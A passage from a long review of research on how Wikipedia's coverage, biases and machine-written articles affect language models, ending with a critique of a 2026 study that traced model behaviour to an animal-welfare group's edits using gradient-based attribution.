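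A 4-gram model suits this comparison because it learns associations only from its corpus, so any difference between two such models must come from the corpora. But it cannot use a clue four or more words back, and it doesn't generalise from one dish to another, so its score doesn't predict what a modern model would learn from the same text. Sparse counts can also distort the score. The formula counts a tie against the Western entity, so a corpus in which neither name ever follows the three preceding words would look less Western than it is. The paper does not report how often this happened.

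Readers of an Arabic encyclopedia presumably want articles about France as well as Tunisia, while a newspaper in Beirut has less need to cover both. The finding is therefore a better reason to train on local news alongside Wikipedia than to criticize Wikipedia's editors.

### Causes outside the corpus

Two years later, Naous and Xu showed in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) that the balance of subjects is only part of the explanation. They translated the test into English, enlarged it to 58,086 entities, and added a task in which a model has to pick out the entity from a passage. In Arabic, Meta's Llama 3.3 picked out 95.6% of Western places and 80.7% of Arab ones. With the same passages in English, it picked out 99.9% and 98.6%. For drinks and authors, though, the model did slightly better on the Arab names even in Arabic.

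If the model simply knew less about Arab places, it should have struggled in English too. Naous and Xu found several features of written Arabic that make the names harder to recognise:

- Many Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" means "flipped", while the Arabic spelling of "lasagne" means only lasagne. On frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, the largest models barely reached 70%, compared with nearly 90% for those without one.
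- Farsi, Urdu and other languages share the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Farsi word for "weight", and models did worse on names that were common in those languages.
- Tokenizers tend to store frequent words as single tokens. Models did worst on Arab place names stored this way, especially those with a second meaning, and the problem grew with very large Arabic vocabularies.

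As a result, models did worse on names that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus than on those that appeared a few thousand times. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models recall common facts best, because Gottesman and colleagues counted passages about an entity, while Naous and Xu counted appearances of a string of letters, most of which may have meant "flipped" rather than the name.

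The web corpus was a stand-in for the models' actual training text, which is not public, and the results are correlations. They still make it unlikely that choosing better Arabic text would close the whole gap. Closing part of it would require a different tokenizer or more training on distinguishing the senses of a word.

### Gender bias in nine editions

Chen and colleagues compared nine language editions, mainly to study gender. They trained word embeddings on each edition and used seven pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man" or "queen" and "king", to find the direction in the embeddings that best separated female words from male ones. They then scored each profession by how closely it pointed in that direction, with positive scores for female and negative scores for male. In English, "nurse" scored 0.32 and "engineer" −0.26.

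Many languages have separate male and female words for the same profession, which complicates measuring gender bias. In the German edition, the male word for a scientist, "Wissenschaftler", scored −0.06 and the female "Wissenschaftlerin" scored 0.32. The male form occurs 32,467 times and the female form 1,354 times, and weighting the scores by those counts gives −0.04. A plain average gives 0.13, which wrongly suggests that the German edition associates scientists more with women.

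With that weighting, professions leaned male overall in most editions and slightly female in the Spanish one. The ranking of editions is not very reliable. In Chinese, no single direction clearly separated the genders, and even "father" came out female. Only two of the 32 professions occurred in the tiny Wolof edition. "Husband" scored as female in all eight languages where it appeared, probably because most mentions of husbands occur in text about their wives. The weighted scores follow a broadly similar pattern across English, French, Arabic, Farsi and several other languages, which suggests that these stereotypes are not limited to the English edition. They don't show that Wikipedia is more biased than other text in any of those languages.

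### Different accounts of the same history

Editors in each language tend to use sources in that language, so two editions can follow the neutrality policy and still disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examines three disputed events in Romanian history, including the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, which is now part of Romania. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the battle had 119 citations between them, and only two appeared in more than one edition.

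Creanga and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify each citation by the side it supported. People who checked a large part of the classifications mostly agreed with them.

| Edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account | Citations supporting the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

The 91% measures one-sidedness, not error, since a citation can support the Romanian account because that account is right. The English article, which has no obvious national stake, also leaned towards Romania.

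For the other two events, the team had the model score versions of the articles from 2005 to 2024. The Romanian article on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, consistently covered Soviet deportations, while the Russian one barely mentioned them until 2024. These scores are less certain because the human checks covered only the citations for Posada. If they are right, the date of the snapshot matters as well as the language, since a developer who downloaded the Russian edition in 2020 got a different account from one who downloaded it in 2024.

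The study covered only three events, chosen for being contentious, so it cannot show how often editions disagree. It also did not train a model on the conflicting articles. Instead, it had a language model summarise conflicting Romanian and Turkish accounts of Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. The model often chose one side's version when simply asked for a summary, but kept both when told to preserve the disagreement. Another language model gave the summaries written under the second instruction a perfect score, which is unsurprising because the grading rewarded what that instruction had asked for.

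Automatic articles could make editions look more alike than they would if people had written every article. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) measures how differently editions frame the same concepts, and checks for this effect. Its audit of 889 articles flagged 13.3% as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, ranging from 7% or less in most European editions to 41.5% in Swahili. Excluding the flagged articles changed the average difference on religious subjects only from 0.034 to 0.032. However, the audit identified bots by their usernames, so it would have missed someone like the author of a million articles in the Egyptian edition.

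### Text written by language models

Bot-written articles are easy to recognise because bots fill in templates. Language models write fluent prose that varies from one article to the next, so researchers have to estimate the share of model-written text with detectors, which are programs that classify text as written by a human or a machine.

For *The Rise of AI Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors on new articles, including about 3,000 added to the English edition in August 2024. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, which were presumably all written by people. The detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles. About one percentage point of that would be false alarms, but the detectors must also have missed some machine-written text, so the team treats its figures as lower bounds. The flagged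 articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their own authors or took one side in a controversy.

The shares were lower in German, French and Italian, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of the web at large, found that detectors are not equally good in every language. It also found that the share of machine-written or machine-edited web pages has grown faster in English than in other languages.

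Figures from 2025 and 2026 cover only programmes run by Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation checked 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 with Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178 (5.8%). Wiki Education began to intervene in mid-2025, and a later update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that flagged work has fallen in each term since. These writers had training and supervision, so their figures are weak evidence about other Wikipedia editors.

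Pangram seems to give few false alarms on this kind of text. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Wiki Education's account of a panel discussion that included Pangram's chief executive, reports that the tool flagged no student work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In the articles it does flag, the facts are often correct and the suggested sources relevant, but the source cited for a particular statement rarely supports it. One lecturer found this problem in every flagged text he examined, and said that chatbots tend to use sources that are free online over books and paywalled research. If that is generally true, machine-written articles would add another bias in sources to the one editors already have.

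In August 2025 the English edition's editors made it easier to delete suspected machine-written articles quickly. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. Techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026) sets out the conditions for two exceptions. Editors may accept basic copyedits to their own writing if the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another edition into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Because some people naturally write like a chatbot, style alone is not enough to justify restricting an editor.

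The ban applies only to the English edition and will be hard to enforce where the evidence is mainly stylistic. Since September 2026 the English edition has also warned editors who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data, and the other editions have done the same since October. An editor can still publish the text by retyping it or ignoring the warning.

### Small editions and the feared spiral

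Small editions have fewer people to catch bad text. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition and began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Nearly all its articles had come from people who did not speak the language. Volunteers working on four African languages told the magazine that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

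The fear is that translation errors will pass from one program to the next through Wikipedia. Someone uses a translation program to add articles in a language they cannot read. Developers train the next program on that edition because there is little else to train on, and the program learns the mistakes as normal usage. People then add its translations to the encyclopedia too.

The evidence so far covers only the beginning of this loop. Developers do train on editions that contain poor translations, although the African figures are volunteers' estimates. But none of these studies has followed a translation program through the loop and shown that it got worse. The experiment on the Egyptian edition comes closest, but it could not separate the effect of the templates from the effect of having less text.

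Given the amounts involved, the fear is at least more reasonable for small languages than for English. If a Wikipedia edition supplies 20% of the training text in its language and half of the edition is bad translation, that bad translation makes up 10% of the training text in the language. If 5% of English Wikipedia were machine-written, that 5% would make up about 0.01% of the text in the first phase of Soofi S's training.

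Developers can avoid nearly all chatbot-written text in the English edition by using a snapshot from before late 2022, but they lose everything editors have written since. This would help much less with the Egyptian Arabic or Cebuano editions, because programs had already produced most of their articles by then.

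## Tests of finished models

Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model, so most research on these models tests them after training. Researchers ask a finished model about people, places and things, then compare its answers with Wikipedia's content. These tests can show which subjects a model gets wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about which training data its answers came from.

### Guessing from a name

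A model can answer correctly about someone it has learned nothing about, because names contain clues. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) showed this by testing BERT on the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT predicted "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane.

To measure how much such guesses raised BERT's score, they took an existing set of fill-in-the-blank questions and deleted those whose answers could be guessed from a name. One filter removed questions whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Another tested people's first and last names separately. For a question about the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the team had BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language", did the same for "Marais", and deleted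 the question if "French" was among the top three answers to either. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

BERT's score fell from 29.2% on the full set to 20.2% on the remaining questions. A version of BERT that received a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links in place of each name scored almost the same on both (29.1% and 28.2%), so the remaining questions were probably not much harder in themselves. However, the name filter used BERT's own associations, which makes the shorter test harsher on BERT than on other models.

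Guesses of this kind are right for most people but wrong for those whose names don't match their language or country, such as many descendants of immigrants. A model that has learned little about someone has little besides the name to base a guess on, so coverage bias could lead to stereotyping as well as missing knowledge. Poerner and colleagues did not test whether BERT relied more on names when the person was obscure.

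### Famous people with ordinary first names

A first name can also lead a model to bring a famous person into a text about someone else. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave models a sentence that ended in a first name and checked whether the most likely next word was a celebrity's surname. They used the first names of people often in American news and of prominent people from history. The four openings ranged from the name alone to "I want to introduce you to my best friend" followed by the name.

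| Model | Main training text | News figures, average | Historical figures, average | Historical figures, "best friend" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-2, largest version | Web pages, without Wikipedia | 44.7% | 33.6% | 14.1% |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% | 37.5% |

The model trained on Wikipedia completed more than a third of the historical names even when the sentence introduced a friend. GPT-2 was more likely to complete the names of people in the news. It gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after "Donald" alone and 34.1% after the "best friend" opening.

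This comparison is unusually useful because GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training text. The three models also differ in design, so training text may not explain the whole contrast. Model size probably doesn't explain it, since all four versions of GPT-2 favoured news figures over historical ones.

Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether these associations affected reading comprehension. They wrote 26 short passages with questions about two people, then swapped the people's names. The swap should have changed only the name in the answer, but it changed which of the two people a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD chose in 9.8% of cases on average, and in 34.6% of those involving the name "Hillary". When the team first trained the model on a set of reading exams, the figure for "Hillary" fell to 17.1%. Further training on other text can evidently weaken such an association,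 though it did not remove this one.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, related a model's accuracy to the amount of relevant text in its training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since among 300 such documents they examined for different questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

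BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This shows that questions about rare facts were not hard to understand, but they might still have been harder in other ways.

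A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause. The team chose 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a collection of web pages, which removed about 30% of it. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on everything. The new model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the difference was small on questions with few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. The new model had also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so the deleted documents may not account for the entire drop.

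Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page. They turned facts from Wikidata into about 14,000 questions and tested ten models. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least visited subjects. GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 25% and 16%. Larger models improved on smaller ones mostly on questions about popular subjects. Popularity made no visible difference to accuracy on questions about which country something belonged to, probably because models could guess the answer from the name.

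Mallen and colleagues expected that making models larger, within practical limits, would do little to improve their accuracy on obscure subjects. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size, but so slowly that a version of BLOOM would need an estimated 10¹⁵ parameters (in the paper's introduction) or more than 10¹⁸ (in its results section) to match people. Tests of newer models suggest that both teams were too pessimistic.

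Both teams found that supplying a relevant Wikipedia passage helped most with rare facts. With such passages, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo beat the much larger GPT-3 on the least popular questions. But this remedy also depends on the editors' coverage, because some people have no Wikipedia article to retrieve.

### People who share a name

Popular subjects can also interfere with obscure ones that share their names. Wikipedia has more than 20 entities called Michael Jackson, according to *Namesakes*, a dataset released in 2021. A model that reproduces the proportions in its training text would probably favour the best-known one unless the context indicates another.

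A fair test has to include less famous entities too. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) provides sets of questions about entities with the same name, at least one of them famous. To demonstrate that it can tell people apart, a search system has to find the musician Abe Lincoln when the question is about him, as well as the article on Abe Lincoln the president.

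Chatbots can blend together people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses 500 shared names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. Each name has 4.6 possible subjects on average. When asked for a biography, a model can combine statements that are each true of someone with that name but do not all describe the same person. Checking one sentence at a time would not reveal the mistake.

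Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that a common pattern can override a rarer one when a prompt involves both. They found that errors became more frequent as the imbalance grew. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) likewise attributes such errors to both a lack of data and competition between pieces of knowledge. If so, a model might learn about an obscure chemist from ten passages, but not if she shares her name with a footballer who appears in a thousand.

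The effect varies between models, and context can overcome it. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could recognise historical people from the Mongol world whose names appear in different scripts. When the models had only the names, prominence was clearly related to accuracy only in Luna. Gemini and Qwen3-8B showed weaker relationships that were no longer significant after a correction for testing five models. With passages from historical sources, all five models matched all 54 pairs, but perfect scores could hide a small remaining advantage for prominent people.

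### Choosing the more familiar answer

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed how frequency affects a model's choice between two entities in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. In their example, Brazil is larger than France, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo-2's training text, so a model that picks the more common name as the larger country is wrong.

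They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text plus a few correct comparisons. At each saved stage of training, they used three features to predict which entity the model would choose: its position in the question, the true values, and the difference in frequency,

log [ count(e₁) / count(e₂) ]

where count(e) is the number of times the model had met entity e so far. They judged a feature's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

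Early in training, the models' choices were best explained by how common each name was. Later, the models tended to pick whichever entity came first, or whichever came last. They learned to compare the true values only if correct comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. Even then, they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

When the team selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models' preference for frequent names became much weaker and they learned the task sooner. This is evidence that uneven coverage causes the preference, but it is not quite conclusive, because the selected text also covered different subjects, with less about American politics, for instance, and more about Madagascar.

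The order was similar in OLMo-2. In the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor on 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. By the end of pretraining, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models could compare countries by area, but the two smaller models could not. Wikipedia made up only about 0.1% of OLMo-2's training mixture, so nearly all of these differences in frequency came from other text.

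Larger models still sometimes confuse similar entities. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,500 questions about which of two similar athletes, musicians or buildings fitted a description. The model answered 88.6% correctly and scored lowest on buildings (82.6%).

### What recent models can recall

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on entities from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They removed the passage that named each entity and tried three prompts to get the model to produce the name. The models recalled roughly half the names, and Llama and Mistral did somewhat better than Qwen.

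That figure is probably too high. One success in three counted as recall, and the test used entities mentioned in the passages, which were not necessarily the subjects of the articles. An article about an obscure village may mention France, which any model can name. The team needed only a rough division because they wanted to detect from a model's internal representations whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt.

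Leading models store far more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and separated facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall when asked. They asked each question eight times and graded it as

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on either of two prompts that include the article's text up to the missing name. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about it, two of which test the fact in reverse. For example, one question might be where Oasis played their first show, and a reversed one might be which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

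GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before answering), they could not recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking, they could not recall 11% or 12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, popularity, measured by page views, affected storage and recall differently.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth of pages | Gap in percentage points |
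|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

So the model had learned most of the rare facts but often failed to produce them. The first row may somewhat overstate how many it had learned, because the prompts contain about 100 words of the article. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from those words, but a strong model may still have guessed some.

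The accuracy gap between well-known and rare subjects also appears in longer answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and cars for accuracy. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known examples and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, and found that the effect of popularity depended on the model. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

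In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked about more obscure subjects and found more facts that leading models had not learned. Some questions are about computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations, and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer these reliably. Among open models of known size, the overall score rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

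Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to depend less on model size and more on better use of what models have stored. Li's results suggest that this holds only for subjects about as prominent as those in Wikipedia. A developer who wants a model to also answer questions about the obscure computer scientists would probably still need a larger model or a search tool.

### Having a model write its own encyclopedia

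Another approach lets the model choose the subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to related subjects. The model then wrote articles on those subjects and repeated the process until it had written about a million. Llama and DeepSeek models wrote about 120,000 each.

The researchers split a sample of the articles into single claims and had another model compare these with Wikipedia. Of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, 567 had a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%. Accuracy seemed to fall with distance from the starting point, Bush. Wikipedia supported 94% of claims one link away and 56% six links away, but the share it contradicted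 never rose above 2%.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model mostly has more knowledge than Wikipedia can confirm, which is too favourable to the model. An article about a minor chemist is unlikely to say which prizes she did not win, so an invented prize would usually count as unsettled rather than false. The 30.5% must therefore mix true details with inventions, and the test cannot separate them.

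The choice of subjects is more directly relevant to coverage bias. For 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, other reputable sites had usable evidence, and it supported 57.6% of the claims about them. The model can therefore write about at least some subjects that Wikipedia omits. The three models also chose very different subjects, and only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. Saeed and Razniewski mention earlier work on a collection of facts from another model, in which women were better represented than in Wikipedia. They link this to developers' attempts to reduce bias, so training after the first stage may partly offset a skew in the training text.

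The process stopped before it had followed every link, so a missing article doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. The browsable edition in *LLMPEDIA* (2026) marks the pages where this happened. The system can also merge subjects with identical names, such as the German city of Dresden and an American town, which hides some lesser-known subjects.

### Why these tests rarely single out Wikipedia

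A subject that is prominent on Wikipedia is usually prominent elsewhere too. Kandpal and colleagues measured this by counting the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in Wikipedia and in four larger collections. Rankings of the questions by these counts were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. If a model does better on people with popular Wikipedia pages, it may have learned about them from Wikipedia, from newspapers or from both. Page views are an even less direct measure of what a model was trained on, since they measure readership, not the amount of text.

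Wikipedia may contribute least to what a model knows about famous people. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained versions of OLMo-2 on new documents, either by repeating each one or by adding a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers on the same material. With the total amount of text held equal, all but the smallest model recalled the material better when it came in varied forms. The web offers this variety about famous people, while an obscure person may have only a Wikipedia article and copies of it. The documents were scientific papers, court opinions and medical cases, so the result may not apply fully to biographies.

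Asking a model for its source is not a reliable way to find out where it learned something. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models invented 86% or more of the references they gave from memory. The researchers improved a small model's citations by training it to connect facts with document titles, but ordinary models have not had this training.

Some designs partly avoid the problem:

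- Shwartz and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of text, and the Wikipedia model had its own pattern of errors.
- Kandpal and colleagues removed documents and retrained. They removed web pages of every kind, but a researcher could use the same method to delete only Wikipedia articles and their copies.
- The Pleias team matched selected and unselected subjects for page views, so general fame can't explain why its model knew so much less about the unselected ones.
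- *Dated Data* (2024) compares documents in a training corpus with successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia article. A close match to one version identifies the text as Wikipedia's, even if it came from another site.

Most of these tests also take their subjects from Wikipedia or Wikidata. They can compare a famous chemist with one whose article gets few visitors, but a chemist without an article seldom appears in the questions. The tests therefore probably understate the full effect of obscurity. Li avoided this problem for computer scientists by drawing them from databases of research papers. Similar lists exist for other professions, and researchers could use them to compare people with and without Wikipedia articles who have had similar amounts of coverage elsewhere.

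## Tracing a model's behaviour to particular edits

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document changed a model's loss on a particular question. Brunet and colleagues did this for word embeddings and checked their estimates by removing articles and retraining. Retraining a large language model once per document would be too expensive, so researchers approximate the effect mathematically. In 2026 a team used two of these methods to argue that a few volunteers' Wikipedia edits had changed how language models handle animal welfare.

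### Comparing gradients

A model's loss on a document has a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that gives how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training on the document moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same step also changes the model's loss on other text. For a document d and a question q, the change is roughly

change in L(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

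where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the question's gradient is (2, −1) and η is 0.01. A document with the gradient (3, −2) gives a product of 8, so training on it lowers the loss on the question by about 0.08. A document with the gradient (1, 2) gives a product of zero and makes no difference.

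*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of this method called TrackStar. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so that a few erratic parameters don't dominate, and compresses the billions of entries to 65,536. It then reduces the weight of patterns common to all the questions in a test, and scales every list to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant documents often have large gradients. In one comparison, this scaling raised the share of facts for which a supporting sentence appeared in the top ten results from 11% to 36%.

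TrackStar needs only the finished model, and a researcher can reuse the compressed gradients for any number of questions. But it compares gradients at the end of training, when a fact the model learned early may leave little trace in them. It can also score text that the model never trained on, so a high score does not prove that a document was in the training data.

### Working back through a training run

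Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, took a more exact approach. They give each training document i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the document counts normally and 0 if it is left out. If f is the finished model's loss on a question, then

change in f from removing document i ≈ −∂f/∂wᵢ

For example, if the derivative is −0.003, removing the document would raise the loss by about 0.003. MAGIC calculates the derivative by working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it computes how slightly changing the document's weight would have changed the parameters, and how that change would have affected the later steps.

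To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B model many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while two earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when more data was left out, because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly.

With MAGIC, each question takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes work on handling many questions at once. MAGIC also covers only the part of training that the researcher replays. If the replay starts from a model that has already finished pretraining, MAGIC gives no information about the pretraining text.

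### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to test whether the documents that state a fact are also the ones that most influence a model's answer. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the web collection C4, and 5,415 facts written as unfinished sentences, such as one to be completed with the country Carleton College is in. They searched for relevant text among 19.6 million sentences from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and then among all 365 million passages in C4.

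"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" measures influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recording how much the probability of the right answer rises. It averages this increase over the ten highest-ranked texts for each fact, and compares TrackStar, its method for finding influential training texts, with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

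| Text searched | How the texts were chosen | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Known to state the fact | All | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| C4 | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

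BM25 was better at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar retrieved had more than twice as much effect on the model's answer. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than what TrackStar retrieved.

Many of the influential texts seem to have helped the model guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a question about a man's native language, the top result was a passage stating that he was born in Amsterdam. Other texts made the answer more familiar, and 62% of the top results contained at least part of the answer. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast about video games for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

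A Wikipedia sentence that matches a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot learned the answer there. The gap between the texts that state a fact and the texts that influence the model's answer narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in today's models. Measuring influence with one extra step at the end of training is also only a substitute for finding out what the model would have answered if it had never trained on the text.

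### The study of 125 edits

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and 90 other questions about the same entities, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

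The TrackStar experiment paired 36 of the group's sections with sections on other matters from the same articles, such as a company's history. It ranked all 72 sections for each question, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The group's sections made up 68.0% of the top five for animal-welfare questions and 51.7% for other questions, where chance would give 50%. In the top fifteen, the figures were 63.7% and 48.3%.

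The MAGIC experiment used the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on 236 documents. Half were the group's edits, with seven empty entries removed, and half were random passages from other Wikipedia articles. The experiment had five runs, each with the documents in a different order. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal-welfare questions were all the group's edits. For the other questions, the group's edits made up four to six of the top ten, about what chance would give.

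The edits that most often reached the top ten gave concrete details, such as a supermarket's pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027. Short statements of a politician's position ranked lower. The order varied between runs, so the finding about which edits work best is tentative.

In the last experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the unrelated passages, then measured each copy's perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model.

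| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

On animal-welfare text, the model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity than the one trained on unrelated passages. Brazilek and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how language models handle its topics.

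### What the comparisons leave open

The results may show only that text about a topic teaches a model about that topic. For a question about a supermarket's treatment of hens, the MAGIC experiment compared the influence of 118 documents about animal welfare with that of 118 random passages. Few of the random passages can have mentioned supermarkets or hens, so it would have been surprising if they had been more influential. The fine-tuning results have the same explanation. They are also nearly symmetrical, since training on the unrelated passages lowered perplexity on those passages by 29% compared with training on the edits.

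Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they need animal-welfare text by other writers to tell whether the group's framing matters. They chose not to compare the edited articles with the earlier versions because the two would overlap too much. But that comparison is the one that would measure the effect of editing, because without the group, a model would have trained on the earlier version rather than on a random passage about something else.

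The TrackStar experiment has better controls, because both sections in a pair come from the same article. However, it shows only that the model's gradients for animal-welfare questions resemble its gradients for animal-welfare text. BM25 might well have ranked the sections similarly by matching words, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

At least one influential edit was probably absent from the pretraining text. It describes activists' criticism of a development bank for financing intensive animal farming. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, an online summary of the study, lists the African Development Bank among the edited articles, and the current article cites a September 2025 newspaper report for this criticism. Meta's model description, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the pretraining data. The model was most likely first trained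 on this edit when the researchers fine-tuned it.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The paper's abstract describes the animal-welfare text in the perplexity test as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes training on all 118 edits and then testing on the same set. If the methods section is right, some of the 32% reflects memorization of those passages. The example questions also have no answers attached, so the loss probably measured how well the model predicted the wording of the questions. A model trained on 118 passages about animal welfare will predict the phrase "animal welfare policy" better, regardless of what it would say about the policy.

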